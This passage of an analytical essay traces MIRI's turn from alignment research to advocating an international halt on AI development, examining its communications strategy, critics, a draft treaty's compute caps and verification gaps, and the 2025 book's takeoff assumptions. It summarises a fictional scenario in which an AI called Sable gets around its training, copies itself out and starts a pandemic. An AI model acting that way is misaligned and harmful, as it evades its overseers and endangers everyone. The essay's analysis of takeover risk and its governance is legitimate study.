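The main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba thought that approaching only them would be expensive and probably not enough, because some lacked the background to check MIRI's claims. MIRI therefore also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with national security experience who could think carefully about risk. It did not expect to convince a large majority of the people officials would recognise as AI experts, and did not think it had to. It also wanted to reach voters, since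 elected politicians try to please them. Highly technical readers remained important because they were MIRI's most committed supporters and the best able to find mistakes in its arguments.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and avoid seeming strange. She refused for three reasons. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences were tired of political language and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. And she thought a diluted message could not motivate such a drastic measure. In her view, legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, which would weaken a law meant to prevent extinction until it was useless. They would pass a strong enough law only if they really believed that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children.

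This reasoning depends on a high threshold. If half a moratorium gave half the protection, compromise would make sense, and a blunt organisation that officials stopped inviting would do less good than a tactful one. Duleba accepted that officials might "discount" or disinvite MIRI for a while. She expected its reputation for candour to be worth more in the long run, but had no evidence for this beyond her judgement of audiences. She also distinguished bluntness from carelessness. In October 2023 she had called the wording of the airstrike sentence in TIME a mistake, because MIRI had not foreseen how people would receive it and could have made the meaning clearer.

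MIRI planned to start with durable material, which Duleba called "rock": a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. Interviews and social media posts, which she called "wave", would respond to the news and lead people to the durable material. She left protests and grass-roots campaigns to other groups, since MIRI wasn't especially good at them. MIRI did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

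MIRI also left it to others to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. This was partly because of skill, but Duleba added that nobody could really demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, and "by the time they can, it will be too late". People who expected a gradual takeoff would find this hard to accept, because they think weaker versions of the dangerous abilities will appear first and can be studied. Duleba allowed for such "intermediate or precursor capabilities" and supported the people who demonstrated them. But her remark is closer to Yudkowsky's old warning that nobody can count on having time to react than to the idea that governments will learn during the takeoff.

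### Thiergart's dissent and the critics outside

Lisa Thiergart, the computer scientist in charge of MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities, and the January update printed her objection in a footnote. She had joined the previous year as research manager. She agreed that MIRI could help with a push for regulation in the short term, but thought its longer-term advantage lay in research, which it should redirect towards problems such as how to write safety standards and measure whether an AI meets them. She thought technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, ideally with experimental support, would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

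MIRI took up part of her proposal. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a technical governance team, then made up of Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett. The team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, and advise policymakers. MIRI aimed to have five to eight people on the team by the end of the year.

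Critics outside MIRI worried about the effect on other researchers. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical work. Another thought that MIRI, by giving up on a solution, had already demoralised many motivated young people who might have found one. A third argued that it was too early to despair, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. This critic said that a field can look hopeless until shortly before somebody solves its main problem, and compared these researchers to late 19th-century physicists, who searched for the ether for decades until Einstein dropped the assumption of absolute rest.

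The analogy shows that sudden progress is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it within nine years. The worry about morale is harder to dismiss, because MIRI's prediction is more likely to come true if it persuades the people most likely to solve alignment that nobody can. One reader who had also found the change demoralising replied that people should do what they think works, rather than keep up appearances so that others will try something hopeless.

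Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident that nobody could. He favoured something like a pause himself, and put the chance of a disastrous alignment failure at roughly one half. He worried that if the next few years brought real progress on alignment, or false progress that most people couldn't distinguish from it, MIRI would lose its credibility and might discredit everyone else who called for a pause.

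A MIRI employee replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about the difficulty of alignment, people *should* trust it less on other subjects. The employee was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without it. The employee added that policymakers could not easily verify that a solution was generations away, but they could verify that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. MIRI answered critics who expected political failure essentially as Bourgon had, saying that it expected to fail too but knew of nothing better.

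### Staff, research teams and money

MIRI had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to the forum user Roko. At the start of 2024, its communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work alone for a decade. The team hired three more people by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. At the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

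MIRI's research side shrank when the Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning agents, left at the end of June. MIRI described this as "parting ways" with researchers who would continue independently. The researcher Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had been involved in the decision for much of the first half of the year and was looking for money to continue his work.

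By December, MIRI's change of strategy had produced little public work. A reader of its end-of-2024 update counted two papers from the governance team and four media appearances by Yudkowsky. A member of the communications team replied that the list was incomplete but agreed that public output had been small, because the staff had spent the year hiring, training and preparing larger projects. According to Howe, another reason was disagreement within MIRI about its audiences, which Duleba had concluded by spring was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The senior staff knew how clever insiders misread their arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary people, and each group doubted the other's approach. MIRI had learned that the public was more willing to listen than it had thought, but it didn't know what would persuade them.

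MIRI's spending stayed within its earlier range after the change in strategy. In its end-of-year update, MIRI expected to have spent $5.6 million in 2024, compared with $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It planned to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Its reserves of $16 million would last just over two years, so it cancelled a planned fundraiser. It didn't know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund political work.

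### Other possible causes

An organisation that explains its own decision may leave out motives that look bad, or may not know them. Bourgon wrote the update after MIRI had changed direction, for readers who included donors and possible recruits. Saying that MIRI had found alignment harder and the public more reasonable than expected is also more flattering than saying that its research had failed and journalists kept calling.

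Some evidence supports a less flattering explanation of MIRI's turn to communication, which is that it had money but no main programme, and so had good reason to welcome a new purpose. MIRI had been cutting back its alignment research since late 2020, its staff was small, and its spending in 2022 was the lowest since at least 2019. Large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had raised its reserves, which stood at about $20 million in October 2023. In the announcement of MIRI's new leadership, Soares said that morale had been low. Bourgon wrote in a comment under it that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about and had found nothing to replace it.

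The end of MIRI's research programme made the turn easier, since MIRI had no large project to abandon, but it doesn't explain why the turn happened in 2023. MIRI had already gone about two years without such a project and hadn't started a political campaign. A need for money doesn't explain the timing either, because MIRI could have lived on its reserves and knew that the new strategy might drive away its old donors.

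Demand for commentators fits the date much better. Howe writes that in 2023 the media wanted more interviews with MIRI's spokespeople, especially Yudkowsky, than MIRI could supply. Yudkowsky may have accepted invitations, found the audiences friendly and continued, and MIRI may have later written a strategy around what he was already doing. But demand fell in 2024, and MIRI kept hiring writers and put more effort into durable material than into responding to the news. Reluctance to disband its communications team might explain why MIRI kept the team, but would hardly explain why it hired three people in early 2024.

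MIRI had also long believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and make them build it faster. Duleba, who had heard this from older colleagues, wrote in October 2023 that many at MIRI no longer thought silence could help, because AI had already attracted so much money and attention. This reason to speak doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations, because MIRI would have had less to lose by speaking even if the public had been hostile and MIRI had been no gloomier than before.

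The most useful evidence about the order of events is another employee's comment on the same announcement. The employee recalled that MIRI had already joined public calls to stop AGI by late December 2022. It did so mostly on principle, because it had no better idea than to state its real views and hope that this would help. Its optimism about policy mostly came later, in 2023.

This is only one person's memory, but it is more believable because it makes MIRI look less strategic than the official account does. It also suggests that the two stated reasons mattered at different stages: pessimism, and perhaps the declining value of silence, led MIRI to say publicly that people should stop, and the friendly response then led it to make this its main work. This sequence does not fit a strict version of the receptivity explanation, in which MIRI kept quiet until it saw that people would listen.

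### Visible progress and belief in a gradual takeoff

A defender of the takeoff explanation can accept all of this and still point to ChatGPT as the obvious reason the public had become readier to listen. ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. It was impressive enough to make people think about where AI was heading, but far too weak to take over the world. This fits Christiano's argument that weaker versions of powerful AI would come first. If a secret project had instead gone from obscurity to superintelligence in a week, voters could not have tried an early version and senators would not have held a forum about it.

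Duleba gave much the same explanation in October 2023. She wrote that AGI no longer felt like science fiction to ordinary people now that they could use GPT-4. "They're ready to hear it," she wrote, and she expected them to become readier as AI visibly improved. Gradual progress may therefore have made the public more receptive to people who did not believe in a gradual takeoff.

Yudkowsky's own forecasts strengthen this defence. In 2013 he expected commercial systems to remain well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. A critic of the communications plan recalled that he had once imagined a small group writing the decisive program, and had played down neural networks and the importance of computing power. Instead, large companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text to build systems that could hold a conversation, and sold them to the public. The period before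 superintelligence had so far gone more as the gradualists expected.

The defence is probably right about what happened, but it replaces a claim about belief with one about events. ChatGPT arrived before AI had reached roughly human ability, and so before takeoff in the sense used here. It showed that the approach to takeoff could be long and public, but that is little evidence of how fast the last stage will be. MIRI's plans did assume that some time remained, since writing a book only makes sense if people will be alive to read it. But that is a belief about the date, and the poll's median of nine years is enough to support it.

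The staff who changed their minds because of GPT-4 concluded that fewer discoveries than they had thought might stand between existing systems and one that could destroy the world. The takeoff explanation requires a different conclusion, that a gradual takeoff would give governments time to watch and respond.

The employee who answered Wei Dai said that their priorities would have been different if alignment were easier. If people could safely use an AI for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, the employee would rather use one to stop everyone else from destroying the world. They would not have wanted to reduce that plan's chances to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree on monitoring large computing clusters. The plan is close to the local strategy that Yudkowsky preferred in 2008. If belief in a gradual takeoff had caused MIRI's turn, losing that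 belief should have ended it, but the employee would have returned to the local strategy without changing their mind about takeoff.

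## The draft treaty and what it assumes about takeoff

In 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team worked out how governments could carry out the halt that Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME. It published a comparison of the halt with other strategies in May and a complete draft agreement in November. Anyone who drafts a treaty has to decide when governments should act and how much time they will have. The draft is therefore better evidence of what MIRI assumes about takeoff than a speech or an article, even where the team doesn't discuss the subject.

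### The alternatives to a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favour the first, which is to build an off-switch and later use it for a halt that might last decades. In the second, the United States could run a national project that races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, a "light-touch" approach, governments could continue to leave private companies mostly alone. In the fourth, the great powers could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

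Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers. One of them, "lock-in", means the world gets stuck with a harmful regime, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
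| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement, and they depend heavily on the assumption that alignment is hard. Someone who expected the American government to align its superintelligence would rate the national project much more favourably. Even then, the project would have to keep its lead, protect its models from theft, avoid a war with China and prevent anyone in Washington from using the superintelligence to seize power. Barnett and Scher think the light-touch approach can't last, because governments will step in once private AI has military importance. They also expect foreign states to steal the companies' models before the companies can protect them.

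Barnett and Scher's objection to relying on sabotage is the one most relevant to takeoff. Each country would have to notice a dangerous project and disable it before the owner gained a decisive advantage. Spies and saboteurs might get many chances during a takeoff of several years, but perhaps none during a takeoff of one week. Barnett and Scher don't mention takeoff speed here. They say rivals can see and disrupt projects today because training needs many thousands of chips, and they worry that this might change.

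An appendix to the paper lists the assumptions that would affect the team's plans if they were wrong. One is that AI will go from around human level to superhuman in "less than a decade (and potentially much faster)". This covers a takeoff of eight years as well as one of eight days, so the team did not commit to a fast takeoff. The paper presents the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole, so it does not show whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind. But we can still ask whether the team's plan would work if takeoff were fast.

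### Who joins and what they give up

Four members of the team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), set out the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They present it as an example for negotiators to revise, and describe most of its numbers as guesses.

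The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could enter later. The council could initiate action only if all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would inspect facilities, keep records and propose changes to the limits, though any council member could veto those changes. Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to anyone outside the coalition. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

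The draft treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

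These limits would have been strict even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that summer, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP.

Members would also have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register all such clusters, but an appendix expects the smallest to take two years to find. Under the appendix, authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. This timetable is more believable because a few dozen chips in an office building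 are hard to find, but members who followed it would miss the deadline in Article V.

Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody used the registered chips for forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a company limited to slow cables could run models for its customers but not train new ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The owner would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't verify.

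The restrictions on research would probably be the most controversial. They cover better ways of training general AI, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it.

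If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, or immediately in an emergency, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

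### A halt before the danger appears

Under this agreement, governments would stop AI development before anyone had observed a dangerous ability. Like Yudkowsky in TIME, Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. They particularly want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, because such systems might produce far superhuman AI within "months or a few years".

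They also oppose waiting because enforcement would get harder as models become more capable. If a model is dangerous only because somebody might use its methods to train a stronger one, governments can control training and leave ordinary use alone. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or do AI research simply by running, governments have to monitor everyone's use of it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that ordinary use of existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The relatively light controls on existing models depend on that judgement, which is now more than a year old.

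The training cap is set low because nobody knows how much training compute makes an AI dangerous, and this safety margin also gives governments time to respond to a violation. According to the draft's appendix, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little under three hours. The suggested standard for inspectors' access is 12 hours' travel from an international airport, so a government that seized its own registered data centre could break the cap before they arrived. This would do little harm if AI only becomes dangerous far above the cap. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, the same data centre would need almost four months to reach it. Had the cap been set at 10^27 FLOP, governments would not have those months to respond.

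Those months come before a takeoff. If a forbidden AI had already begun a week-long takeoff, the five days allowed for an explanation would use up most of that week. The agreement can work against a fast takeoff only if members discover the project while it is still gathering chips or training its model, so it depends on the approach to takeoff being slow and visible. A gradual takeoff would make the agreement safer by giving members further chances to discover the project, but the agreement doesn't depend on one.

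Some provisions let governments adjust the rules as they learn more. The technical body would test permitted models, change the limits in response and pause a training run if its results were alarming. MIRI also suggests that a crisis or near miss might create the political will for an agreement, and doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole draft at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could then set up secure communication channels, notify each other of large training runs and test methods of verification before negotiating binding limits. These steps could take years, so the plan assumes that takeoff won't start too soon, but it assumes nothing about how fast takeoff would be.

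### A cap that has to fall

A fixed cap becomes weaker as people learn to train AI more efficiently. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a training run at the cap produces a model that would have needed r^t times as much computing power at the start. To keep the best permitted model at the same level, governments would have to lower the cap to

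C(t) = 10^24 / r^t.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that r, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, is about 3. After three years, a fixed cap would then allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective training. To cancel that gain, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the gain would be 216-fold, and the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

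The sixfold case is much worse, because 4.6 × 10^21 is below the 10^22 at which monitoring begins. Unless governments lowered that threshold too, a developer could train a model as capable as those they had banned three years earlier, without asking anyone. With threefold improvement, this would become possible after a little over four years.

The limit on unregistered chips has the same problem. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so using them to break the cap is impractical. But after three years of threefold annual improvement, they could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. To keep the limit equally effective, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about 0.6. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the new limit would equal about two to six home computers. With sixfold annual improvement,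 it would fall below a single home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's computers at home, and think it would be wrong to try.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.2, a fixed cap would allow only 1.7 times as much effective training after three years, and about six times as much after ten. But a single discovery could undo this slowdown. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

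Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has been improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to threefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the computing power required halves about every eight months, or improves 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the likely rate at several times a year, and possibly ten or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

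The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's own Technical Governance Team. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft agreement, put the improvement at 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had used data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on the first, general phase of training. The new estimate covers 2023 to 2025, includes the later phases and follows the most efficiently trained models over time. Critics objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests and that test questions leak into the training data, both of which would make recent models look more capable than they are. The post's author agreed that these were important limitations.

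| Yearly improvement | Gain after three years | Cap needed to stand still (FLOP) | Time 16 H100s need to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |
| 16-fold | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4.3 hours |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

The last two rows assume that research continues at full speed, which the agreement is meant to prevent. If the new estimate is even roughly right, they show how much the agreement depends on its research restrictions. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gains come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, governments would have to control how people select and generate data, which seems harder than stopping them from publishing a new algorithm.

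The procedure for lowering the cap is also weaker than it looks. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower cap, so either could restore the old one by refusing.

### Why a halt no longer looked impossible

Yudkowsky had called a halt impossible in 2008, but it looked more enforceable by 2025 because the most capable models now required thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies could make.

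Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the production of the fast memory the chips need. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. Control of this supply chain has some gaps. China is developing its own, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

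If only a few countries can build superintelligence, far fewer governments have to agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but restrained nobody else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But they think a coalition led by both countries could persuade everyone else to stop, or prevent them from continuing, if it was sufficiently afraid of superintelligence. The agreement doesn't need every country's consent, because the coalition could cut off a holdout's supply of chips.

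This shows who can start a takeoff, but not how long it will last. Somebody could believe that only five companies can build a self-improving AI and still expect it to reach superintelligence within a week. The large data centres might even speed this up, since the AI could run many copies of itself at once. MIRI could therefore come to see a halt as enforceable without moving closer to Christiano's view of takeoff.

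It is less clear that the scarcity of chips caused MIRI to change its strategy. Yudkowsky still described hardware as widely available in June 2022, nine months before he asked governments to track it, and advanced chip manufacturing did not become concentrated in those nine months. He may have decided to ask for a halt first and then looked for a way to enforce it, in which case the chip argument helped make the proposal credible but wasn't the original reason for it.

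### Cheating, war and the power of states

A country could cheat by hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Small clusters are also slow, since 100 H100s would need about four months to reach the cap. Telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is a greater difficulty, and Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it would make compliance particularly hard to verify.

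Another weakness is that short-notice inspections require the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards, including whistleblowers and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. These might reveal a violation, but the accused country could still veto any finding against it. Its rival would then have to choose between tolerating the project, leaving the agreement and using force.

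One objection to allowing force is that it could cause a war, which critics had already said about Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider attacking a dangerous AI project anyway if they understood the threat, and that clear rules make a surprise less likely. Attackers would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and stop once the threat was gone, and they could not annex territory or overthrow a government. In a related post, Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

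Members would also promise not to treat a legitimate strike as aggression, but this doesn't answer the earlier objection about countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects self-defence against an armed attack. Most governments would probably deny that training an AI counts as an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Like the raid on Osirak, these were attacks by strong countries on much weaker ones. Because the coalition would include both the United States and China, it too would mostly face weaker countries. This makes the plan less dangerous than an attempt by either power to impose a halt on the other.

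Some people will fear the governments enforcing the halt more than they fear AI, because officials would oversee large data centres, track where researchers work and punish people for doing banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and Barnett and Scher gave even their preferred scenario a medium risk of lock-in. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

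The comparison is a little odd, since the draft's authors don't expect a company to succeed in aligning a superintelligence. But it is a good answer to someone who thinks alignment will be easy and so sees only drawbacks in the agreement. It is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because they would be accepting new government powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may not come for a long time.

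### The end of the halt and AI that needs few chips

A halt could also make the eventual takeoff faster. Companies might accumulate chips and ideas for years and use them all at once when the restrictions ended, so AI would jump ahead instead of improving in steps that people could study.

Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but some of their provisions would reduce the problem. The council could limit yearly AI chip production to replacements and modest growth, and the research restrictions would keep new methods from accumulating. The restrictions would end only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. A single project under worldwide monitoring might then proceed cautiously.

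That might work if the halt ended according to plan. It would do much less if the agreement collapsed, since the registered chips would still exist and every country would have a reason to use its own before the others did. The rule that a departing member must first give up its chips is hard to enforce against a great power. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, but they left this out of the draft. They also considered destroying the existing chips, so that a country would need perhaps a decade to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

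The most serious objection is that superintelligence might not need many chips. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects it to come from a different kind of AI that uses far less computing power than today's language models. Scher and colleagues agree that other approaches would probably need much less, and that their draft treaty would fail if one of them succeeded. They would extend the research restrictions to any approach that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, but they concede that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

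Governments would then again face the lone defector described in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and the speed of takeoff would matter much more. With no large data centre to find beforehand, they might learn of the project only after takeoff had begun.

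## The 2025 book and whether its argument needs a fast takeoff

On 16 September 2025, two months before MIRI's technical team released its draft treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their case for a halt, written for general readers. It is the short book that Duleba had planned, and it is as blunt as she wanted. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the tone might put some people off, but "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening." Scott Alexander observed in his review that MIRI and the more cautious campaigners both refuse to adjust their message for public relations, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations.

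Clara Collier was less impressed, arguing in her review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), that the book's conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares never defend. If she is right, they want a halt partly because they expect a fast takeoff; otherwise, takeoff speed may have little to do with it.

### The argument in eight steps

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which reproduces a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. Together with a review for the website Lawfare by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, it gives roughly this argument:

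1. AI can become far better than people at nearly every mental task, and somebody will eventually build such an AI. Machines can think faster than brains, remember more and copy themselves. In chess and Go they did not stop at the human level.
2. Engineers grow today's AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how the AI will behave.
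3. An AI that learns to succeed at hard tasks will act as though it wants things, and they won't be quite what its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and the result was people who crave ice cream.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who can switch you off. An AI with strange goals would therefore have reasons to get rid of people without hating them.
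5. A superintelligence would win the conflict. The book compares humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.
6. Developers get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure leaves nobody to try again.
7. Anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will therefore kill everyone, however good their intentions.
8. Governments should therefore halt the development of more capable AI worldwide, or at least prepare to. The book would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

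Harms argues that the first four steps do not depend on takeoff speed. That seems right, since an AI can have the wrong goals whether it took a week or ten years to become clever. The fifth step, as in the TIME article, is easier to defend if takeoff is fast, but most of the dispute is about the sixth.

### What the authors say about speed

According to Collier, the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction. Its online supplement covers the subject further, in a passage quoted by a commenter on Vaniver's (2025) forum post about *More Was Possible*. In that passage, an AI improving itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed is "decently likely" but not necessary for the argument. AIs only have to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and it "doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly."

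The same passage does use speed as a reason to act early. It compares waiting until AI is slightly better than everyone at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. The first half of that journey took millions of years and the second took two days. On this account, AI is dangerous at any takeoff speed, and the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason for governments to halt it soon.

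MIRI still expected the last stage to be quick. *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the danger, says that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence. It cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AIs spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before far surpassing them. Harms thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is that takeoff will be extremely rapid and that the first AI to go through it will seize everything.

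Some of the language is milder than it used to be. In 2008 Yudkowsky called sharp jumps in intelligence the dominant probability, which sounds more confident than the supplement's "decently likely". But the 2008 phrase covered jumps of any kind, while the later one is about self-improvement at unprecedented speed. The supplement's wording also may not be Yudkowsky's, since MIRI credits its communications team with assembling it.

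The change is clearer on whether a single AI will get ahead of all the others. The 2008 strategy depended on the first AI past some threshold. The book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait for a day when they can all win, and the supplement describes whether one dominant AI will emerge as a "hard call".

The book barely discusses fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote it to stand on its own and cover the entire core argument. This suggests that they don't consider fast takeoff part of the core. Collier also reports that Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

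Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have kept their expectation of a fast takeoff, perhaps with a little less confidence, and stopped using it as a premise. Yudkowsky was arguing for a fast takeoff in 2021, and MIRI still expected one in 2025. For a change of mind about takeoff to explain the 2023 decision in his case, he would have had to start expecting a gradual takeoff by early 2023 and then change back. That is unlikely, given Collier's main complaint that both men are "persistently unable to update their priors". They may have changed their minds since 2025, but that couldn't explain a decision made in 2023.

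### What kind of suddenness the book needs

Collier objects to the book's statement that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thinks this assumes that existing AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything about it. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, she says, developers will get more than one shot. She adds that progress has so far followed predictable trends, and that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once expected it to pass from one to the other almost instantly.

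The first version of Collier's review made the stronger claim that the whole argument rests on an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement debated in 2008. After Harms objected, Collier conceded in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had chosen the most extreme formulation, which was inaccurate. She still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

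The story in chapters seven to nine is the best place to check this. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems overnight, for sixteen hours. Sable realises that it could do better with more skills and fewer restrictions, and finds a way around its training. It then steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Vaniver points out that Sable considers explosive self-improvement but puts it off because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. It becomes a true superintelligence only after people have lost control, so Harms is right that the story doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

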